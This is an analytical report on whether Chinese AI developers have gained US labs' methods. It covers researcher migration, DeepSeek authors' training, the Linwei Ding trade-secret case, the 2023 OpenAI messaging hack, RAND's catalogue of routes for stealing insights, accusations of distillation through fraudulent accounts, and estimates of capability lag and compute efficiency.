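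The Economist's figures are less reassuring. The share of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Business Times. The two figures come from different sets of conference authors, and the later set probably includes many people who finished their degrees after 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang followed only people who were already at American institutions in 2019, some of them still students. Both findings can be right if researchers who went abroad more recently are more likely to return.

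### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

A survey of one company's researchers is more useful for estimating what that company knows. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had worked and studied only in China, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. For 31 of the 49, that affiliation lasted one year.

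The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two later DeepSeek papers, and the proportions hardly changed. Of 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions and 80 had some tie to the United States. About 70 per cent of those who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China, and the length of their stay in the United States did not predict whether they returned.

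Some of the American ties are probably mistakes. The 2025 study's list of institutions includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for infants, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes merged the records of people with the same name. The study also lists a Wenfeng Liang, which is the name of DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved back and forth between the two countries, although published biographies of the founder describe a career in China. Such errors exaggerate foreign experience, but OpenAlex relies on publications, so it would also miss an internship or company job that produced no paper.

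Zegart and Johnston call the return of researchers to China a "one-way knowledge transfer". The researchers did bring back skills, but the data contain almost no sign that they brought laboratory secrets. The list of American institutions does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google appears once, as one author's current affiliation, so that person may have left DeepSeek for Google instead of joining from it. The other ties are mostly to universities, where researchers publish much of what they learn. The study is good evidence that DeepSeek could understand and use outside research, and that little of this ability depended on training in the United States.

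### Origin as evidence, and the China Initiative

A researcher's origin reveals even less than their training. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast in 2026 that he was 90 per cent sure China already had spies in both companies. Antena 3 reported his claim alongside MacroPolo's 38 per cent figure, as if that figure supported it. Antena 3 also quoted Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who called Coxon's remarks irresponsible.

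Coxon could be right about the companies, but that would not make any particular employee a reasonable suspect. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff, of whom 150 have Chinese degrees, and two of those 150 are spies. Each of the 150 would have a 1.3 per cent chance of being a spy, and an investigator who suspected them all would be wrong about 148.

Investigators in the US Justice Department's China Initiative gave such ties too much weight. The department started the programme in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many of its cases against academics concerned whether they had told American funding agencies about their links to Chinese institutions. Neither Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, nor Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was charged with stealing secrets. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021,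 and prosecutors dropped their case against Chen in January 2022.

The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he did not believe prejudice had driven the prosecutions, but acknowledged that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. The programme also included real espionage cases, including that of a Chinese intelligence officer convicted of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology.

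Such prosecutions may have pushed some people towards China. Sheehan and Zhuang write that high-profile indictments, many of which collapsed, alarmed Chinese research communities in the United States. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. The South Korean report cites another survey, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin, in which 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Visa trouble, the pandemic and better jobs in China also encouraged people to leave, so no one can say how many departures the prosecutions caused.

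### Restrict foreign staff, or keep them

Those who want tighter restrictions begin with the record of espionage. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China's campaign to obtain American technology combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) also quotes John Yang of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, who asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". The United States already restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to China's military.

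Lohn takes China's efforts to acquire American technology just as seriously, but he told the commission that the United States should admit foreign students, make it easier for skilled people to stay and create a more welcoming climate, partly to undercut China's efforts to bring researchers back. He believes American policies that drove foreign researchers away have already helped China recruit. Ma made a similar case in the Washington Post in November 2026, calling for an end to the limits on Chinese graduate students that date from Donald Trump's first term.

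The argument for keeping researchers is strong where people who leave take knowledge with them. Someone who stays at an American laboratory keeps contributing to American research and does not take the laboratory's methods to an employer in China. If the United States had excluded all 100 of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, it would have prevented at most ten moves to China and lost the 87 who stayed, many of whom would presumably have worked in China instead.

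That comparison would be less favorable to retention if return rates have risen as much as The Economist's figures suggest, or if a few senior people have most of the valuable knowledge. Wu or Yao may matter more to a Chinese company than dozens of new graduates. But restrictions on student visas would not have stopped either man from leaving, since both were already working in the United States.

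Beijing also acts as though valuable knowledge moves with people. Since early 2025, Chinese authorities have advised leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, partly because they fear leaks, according to The Business Times. When Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore and Meta tried to buy it, Chinese regulators objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and related data out of China.

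A researcher who stays in an American job can still pass on secrets. Lohn says China has used coercion as well as generous offers to bring researchers back, and similar pressure could turn an employee who stays into an informant. Laboratories can reduce that risk without making assumptions based on where employees were born, by limiting which files each employee can open and checking for unusual copying.

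## What was taken by spies, intruders and mass querying

A lab that checks for unusual copying can discover that someone took its files, but not whether a rival built anything with them. Yet people who write about AI espionage often treat a theft conviction or news of a break-in as proof that China now has the method.

### From exposure to use

To say what a rival gained from a theft, an assessor has to establish four things:

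1. Exposed: someone without permission could reach the insight.
2. Taken: that person copied it, or learned it well enough to pass it on.
3. Understood: the recipient's engineers worked out what it meant and how to apply it.
4. Used: the recipient built it into a model or a computing cluster and gained something by it.

Each link, from exposure to use, needs its own evidence. Access records can show that material was exposed, and copied files can show that it was taken. Evidence that the recipient understood it is mostly in the recipient's internal documents, which outsiders rarely see. To establish use, the assessor needs a finished system and some way to rule out that its builders read the method in a paper or thought of it themselves.

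Doubts multiply along the steps from an intruder reaching a file to a rival using the method in it. Suppose an assessor thinks it 80 per cent likely that an intruder could reach a certain file, and gives each of the three later steps a 50 per cent chance if the one before it happened. The probability that the rival used the method is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Someone who has heard only about the intrusion would probably guess much higher.

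It also matters who took the information. If an employee copies secret files for his own start-up, no foreign government has them until he hands them over or someone takes them from him.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, US prosecutors said he moved confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Prosecutors' counts ranged from more than 500 files to more than 1,000, and their evidence at trial covered over 2,000 pages.

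The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Much of this falls outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, which excludes hardware. The coordinating software comes closest to meeting the definition, because it makes large models cheaper to train and run. A rival who had all the files would still have learned little about how Google trains Gemini.

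While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document he circulated that November, which cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme that offers funding to attract technology specialists.

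In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government. He wrote that the evidence suggested, at most, that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government".

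Ding's theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day short of 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he was also ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen theft.

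The court record establishes that the secrets were exposed and taken. Ding probably understood what he had, since he worked on the same kind of system. The record contains almost nothing about whether anyone used the secrets, because prosecutors did not have to prove use. Courthouse News reports that Ding argued before trial that economic espionage required him to have disclosed the secrets, which he said he never managed to do. Chhabria rejected that reading. There is no public evidence that Zhisuan built a computing platform from Google's designs, or that the files reached anyone else in China.

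The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* sums up the ruling as the government having "proved a theft and did not prove a state". Accounts from before the ruling may be out of date. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published the day after the verdict, describes a theft for the benefit of the People's Republic of China, but the judge has since overturned that part of the verdict.

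### The messages stolen from OpenAI

The intrusion into OpenAI came closer to exposing algorithmic insights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed its newest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been stolen.

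Improve the News' *OpenAI Data Stolen in 2023 Hack*, a digest of the coverage, records the complaint that OpenAI's silence about the hack showed how carelessly AI companies treat espionage. The complaint has some merit. OpenAI itself judged that no government was involved, and no outside investigator had the chance to test that judgement at the time, and a private hacker can also sell what he finds.

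Internal messages may contain much of what papers leave out, so even a small theft of them could have been valuable. But nobody has publicly identified the messages, the buyer (if there was one) or any model that drew on them, and the messages are now more than three years old. The public record shows only that an outsider gained access to OpenAI's discussions in 2023 and took some of them.

### The routes RAND identified

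To catalogue the routes, beyond these two cases, by which an outsider could get an insight without permission, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined a literature search with a workshop RAND held in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists contributed, ten in person and ten remotely. The resulting list has 44 of these routes, or "attack vectors", in nine categories, which include stolen passwords, software flaws, compromised suppliers, surveillance, physical break-ins and human sources.

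RAND had already listed most of these routes in an earlier study of model weights. Six are new, mainly because people can pass on an idea without copying a file. A former employee can explain a method, a stranger can read it off a laptop screen, and someone can draw it out of a researcher by asking the right questions. Internal AI tools are a newer worry, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an engineer restricted work they aren't authorized to see.

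The catalogue lists exposed passwords alongside a military takeover of the laboratory, which is possible but much less common, so the number 44 does not measure risk.

RAND grades attackers by what they can spend on a single operation, with a scale from its earlier study:

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
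| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Level 3 also includes insiders such as Ding, who have far less money than a syndicate but already have access. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so a laboratory that has kept criminals out has little reason to assume it has also kept out China's intelligence services.

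The specialists judged that even the weakest attackers could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes work mostly because the defender made a mistake. Across all levels, the workshop participants put human sources first. That category includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired, but also employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party.

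The ranking is based on expert opinion. Participants marked each route as feasible or not for each type of attacker, and RAND combined the answers into a five-point score. The score can show broad agreement that a route would work, but not how often anyone has used it. Three of the participants specialized in attacks through human sources, and only one in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge how a secret might leave a laboratory than what a rival could do with it. Still, the ranking makes sense for secrets short enough to pass on in conversation.

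### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The thieves we know about are mostly careless. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" in search of investors. While in China, Ding had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office. Even so, prosecutors alleged that Google discovered most of the copying only after it learned of his start-up at the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after the copying began. A trained intelligence officer would presumably not have sought investors.

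A defendant's ineptitude can also weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government, as the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Investigators tend to catch disorganized people, whose links to a state are the hardest to establish.

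Prosecutors have failed against much larger targets. The Pangang case, over DuPont's process for making a white pigment, was the first in which they charged a company owned by the Chinese government under the Economic Espionage Act. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts that after about 15 years, in the middle of the trial, the Justice Department dropped the charges and agreed never to bring them again. A judge sitting without a jury acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker accused of stealing trade secrets, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. From outside, it is hard to tell whether there was no theft or prosecutors could not prove one from evidence held largely in China.

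Companies also keep quiet about intrusions. The one at OpenAI became public more than a year later, and only because people talked to a newspaper. Copying files leaves traces on a company's systems, while a conversation over dinner does not, so the cases that reach court will mostly involve copied files even if people pass on most secrets from memory. American investigators look hardest at connections with China, so public cases provide very little evidence of what other countries have taken.

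The known cases are a minimum, and nobody knows the true total. Each known case would represent about two thefts if investigators catch half of them, or 50 if they catch 2 per cent, and no one has published a detection rate for AI laboratories. An assessor can reasonably say that there have probably been undetected thefts, but not that any particular method was taken in one.

### Jacob Coxon's 90 per cent

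Jacob Coxon estimated a 90 per cent chance that China already has spies in OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on the main training stage of models at the two companies for a total of three years before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He argued that an American lead is worth little if China can steal the latest progress at any time and catch up.

Coxon offered no evidence, as UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes. He seems to be relying on his general knowledge of how the companies work. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he complained that AI laboratories vet their staff far less strictly than defence contractors do, and called for compulsory background checks. A former employee is a decent witness to weak vetting, which makes infiltration easier but doesn't show that anyone has got in. A researcher who works on training would not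 normally know what a company's security team or the FBI had found.

Another insider, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said something similar in March 2025. He assumed that foreign spies had already had some success at American AI companies, and said that some of the secrets they wanted were only a few lines of code. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* also reports that he was then asking the government for help against such spying. Neither man described a case. Their agreement makes the claim slightly more credible, though both may be repeating what people in the industry assume.

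Paul Triolo called the claim irresponsible on social media. His reported remark is too short to include an argument, but the concern is understandable, because a figure like 90 per cent from a former insider sounds like a finding and can cast suspicion on innocent colleagues.

A 90 per cent chance of at least one spy is less extreme than it sounds. In a company with 2,000 employees, each equally likely to be a spy, the chance for each person need only be about one in 870. Given how much a capable state would pay for this information, that isn't absurd. But even if the 90 per cent is right, it covers only the presence of a spy, and Coxon's further claim that China could "step in at any time" requires much more. A spy in the sales department can't read the training code, and one on the training team may see only one project. China would need people or intrusions close to whichever result matters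 next, and it would have to get the result out and put it to use.

### How the number of people with access changes the odds

The same arithmetic shows why it matters how many people know a secret. If each of *n* people leaks it with probability *p* in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The value of *p*, each person's chance of leaking the secret in a given year, is illustrative because nobody has measured it. At 0.5 per cent, a secret that 200 people know has about a 63 per cent chance of leaking within a year, and one that 20 people know has about a 10 per cent chance. Over three years the chances rise to about 95 and 26 per cent, so even a small group is unlikely to keep a secret for decades.

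The result is just as sensitive to *p*. If each person's chance is a tenth as large, 0.05 per cent, then 200 people are about as safe as 20 were before. A laboratory can get the same improvement by including fewer people or more reliable ones, though it is far easier to count people than to measure their reliability.

Real leaks are not independent. In a single night, one intruder in a shared messaging system may get what all 200 people know. If leaks cluster like this, the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than the formula gives, but each one is worse. People also differ in how likely they are to leak. Cutting the group from 200 to 20 may achieve little if the 20 still include an unhappy engineer with debts, who could be a bigger risk than the other 19 combined.

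A leak here means any escape of the secret, including a remark to a friend at a competing American company. The 63 per cent is therefore the chance that the secret was exposed and someone took it. To estimate the chance that a rival state has the method, an assessor still has to work through the rest of the chain.

### Mass querying and the official accusations

A rival can also learn from a laboratory without a spy or a break-in. In distillation, a developer asks an advanced model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the US security agencies accept that the technique itself is legitimate, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains. They object to companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms, through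 accounts that hide who they are.

The most specific figures come from Anthropic. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed roughly 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company most people associate with Chinese distillation. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

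The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors, most of them based in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, but said their makers can sell them for less. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's planned response would worry China's laboratories.

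On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory (AA26-251A). They named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' finding that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. That is a much weaker charge than having directed the extraction. The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By their account, it has narrowed the gap with American models and cut the companies' costs (Edwards, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue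 Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

China denies the accusations. Helen Toner takes Chinese acquisition of American technology seriously, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor in Chinese labs' progress.

American companies are well placed to prove that the querying took place, because it happened on their own servers. They will find it harder to show who was behind an account set up to mislead them, and harder still to learn what that person did with the answers. Some of the queries may have been used for training, and others for testing or ordinary office work. The agencies need to know what happened inside a company before they can call distillation the core of its development. They may have intelligence on this that they can't publish, but readers can't check it. The companies that supplied the public figures also have a commercial interest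 in the conclusion.

Toner's view fits the other evidence better. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained most of the differences among the best models up to early 2025, and DeepSeek's reports describe methods it could not have learned from American models. The agencies may still be right about post-training. They say that the companies wanted reasoning, coding and the ability to carry out tasks independently, which developers add largely at that stage. Distillation could be central to post-training for some of the six companies and still account for a minority of what their models can do.

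### What a rival learns from a model's answers

The training objective shows what passes from one model to the other. When a developer has only the text of the answers, the student model learns by minimizing

*L* = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is a question, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the stronger model's answer, and *q* is the probability the student gives to that token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. Training pushes the student to find the stronger model's answers likely. The formula contains nothing about how the stronger model works or how its developer trained it, only its answers. The student may come to reason in the same style while its makers learn nothing about how to produce that style from scratch.

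DeepSeek tested how well this can work with its own models. Its engineers trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that its larger models had helped to produce. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition. When the engineers instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, it scored 47 per cent. For a small model, training on the larger models' examples was cheaper and worked better than reinforcement learning. They added that going beyond the current limits of AI might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

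A few billion tokens are a tiny fraction of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4, so the queries could not have replaced ordinary training text. But Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek needed for its students in that experiment. If even a tenth of them were good answers to well-chosen problems, they would be useful post-training data that would be expensive to commission from human experts.

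Distillation does not supply the data mixture, the failed experiments, the settings that keep a long training run stable, or the software that runs it. American companies can also limit what users see, as OpenAI did by showing only a summary of o1-preview's reasoning. Queries do occasionally expose a small part of the design. In 2024 a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind worked out the internal width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from its responses.

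A distilling company also doesn't need to understand the stronger model to benefit from it, as a thief of documents would, because its own model learns directly from the answers. But it can learn only from models it can query, and unlike a rival with a stolen training method, it has to query the stronger model again each time that model improves.

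## Inferring a rival's knowledge from its models

An analyst who can't see inside a rival's laboratories can still test the models they release. The analyst measures how far the rival trails, estimates how much of the gap the rival's smaller supply of compute should explain, and attributes the rest to a difference in algorithmic efficiency. This estimate covers all the algorithmic knowledge the rival uses, whether its engineers read it in a paper, learned it from a recruit, stole it or invented it. Because it combines everything into a single number, it doesn't show which methods the rival uses or where they came from.

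### Converting a lag into a difference in methods

The calculation starts from effective compute, *E* = *A* × *C*, with *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *C* for training compute. For two developers on the same date, the rival's efficiency relative to the leader's is

*A*(rival) / *A*(leader) = [*E*(rival) / *E*(leader)] ÷ [*C*(rival) / *C*(leader)]

Nobody can observe *E* directly, so the analyst infers the first bracket from the capability lag, the time between a leading model and a rival's model reaching the same level of performance. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (fivefold from training compute and a cautious threefold from efficiency), the leader has 15^(7/12), or about 4.9, times as much as a rival seven months behind.

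If that rival has a fifth of the leader's compute, the ratio is (1/4.9) ÷ (1/5), which is almost exactly 1. The shortage of compute explains the whole lag, and the rival's methods are as good as the leader's. Other assumptions about compute give very different answers for the same seven months:

| Rival's compute | Efficiency ratio at threefold growth | Rival's methods at threefold growth | Rival's methods at sixfold growth |
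|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 0.21 | 17 months behind | 13 months behind |
| One fifth | 1.0 | Level | 2 to 3 months behind |
| One tenth | 2.1 | 8 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| One sixteenth | 3.3 | 13 months ahead | 5 months ahead |

The last column uses the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2025. Effective compute then grows thirtyfold a year, so seven months corresponds to a factor of 7.3. A rival with a tenth of the compute has an efficiency ratio of 10/7.3, or about 1.4, a difference that two months of progress at the sixfold rate would produce. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's more recent best guess, the same rival's ratio is about 1.

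A rival is "eight months ahead" if it gets as much from a given amount of compute as the leader would after eight more months of average progress. It still may not know what the leader will discover in those months.

The answer depends most on the figure for the rival's compute. At threefold growth, being wrong about the lag by one month changes the answer by about two and a half months, while being wrong about the rival's compute by a factor of two changes it by about seven and a half. It is quite possible that estimates of Chinese compute are off by a factor of two.

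### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI has measured the lag between American and Chinese models, and between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and later published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes its results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

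| Measured by | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
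| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, quoted by Clark | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |

To compare the two countries, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score each day on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then measures how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. An average that includes that early period is a poor guide to the current lag.

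Epoch AI's four-month figure for open models is newer, and it is a reasonable stand-in because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the same page puts the average gap at eight index points, and Epoch AI also finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points amount to about seven months of progress. The two figures differ because the leading score rises in jumps. The four-month figure measures the time since the leading score was last at the open models' current level, not how far it has risen since.

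yaroslavvb makes the same point about GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, when the best closed model already stood at 60. In the formula, four months is a factor of 2.5 in effective compute and seven months is nearly 5.

CAISI borrows its method from exam marking. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability

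*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each 400 points multiply the odds of success by about ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

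GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026 and matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, and the Chinese laboratories appear to have gained two months. Part of the change may come from differences between the tests. CAISI's evaluation of V4 gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning, where V4 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent. The assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test abstract reasoning.

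The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI's May chart showed the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady, and suggests that the agency has a political agenda. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which limits how much it could have influenced the results. But its own figure for GLM-5.2 doesn't fit a steadily widening gap either.

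AISI's estimate is based on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. On these tests, the lag had fallen from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. The lag was somewhat longer when the models had to carry out a long attack.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI's latest evaluation of a Chinese model, covers only hacking and gives no lag in months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. When tested on turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

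In the same month, K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A single figure for how far K3 lags would hide all of that.

### Which compute to count

The *C* in the formula is the compute used to make a particular model, but published comparisons often count the compute of a whole country or company. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. That spending also covers experiments and running models for customers.

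Estimates of training compute exist for individual models, but they are rough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as many. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

An analyst can also use the same data to compare the compute behind models with nearly the same score, which doesn't require a lag. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 with 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 about six months later with slightly more compute. xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025, scored 138.7 with nearly 90 times as many operations as R1. The May 2025 version of R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the compute.

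DeepSeek was anywhere from slightly to vastly more efficient than American companies, depending on which one an analyst picks. Epoch thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, and xAI's inefficiency is not evidence of what DeepSeek knew. A comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is fairer, and it suggests that DeepSeek was well ahead in efficiency, at least on the kinds of task in the index.

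Uncounted chips would shrink that advantage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's AI compute is rented from data centres abroad and that smuggled chips supply a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. An analyst who counted only the chips that Chinese companies make or legally import would miss almost half the supply, and the true total would be about 1.8 times the count. That error would make Chinese methods look more than six months more advanced than they are. Correcting for it involves guesswork because there are no public records of smuggled chips.

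### Flattering tests and unreleased models

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it trailed American models by eight months. If DeepSeek had a tenth of the leader's compute, its methods would be about 20 months ahead of the leader's based on its own results, and about 5 months ahead based on CAISI's.

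The two sets of results differ most on tests that outsiders can't study in advance. In one of these, which CAISI keeps private, the model must rewrite a set of software tools in another programming language. V4 scored 44 per cent on it, against 60 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. On public mathematics competitions, V4 was within a few points of the best models. CAISI ruled out a faulty installation by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

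Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private software test. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores also fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Moonshot's choice of tests favoured its own model even more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them.

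None of this proves that the companies trained on the test questions. A developer can tune a model to familiar kinds of problems without cheating, and American developers also choose which results to report. But an analyst who wants to compare methods should use private tests where possible.

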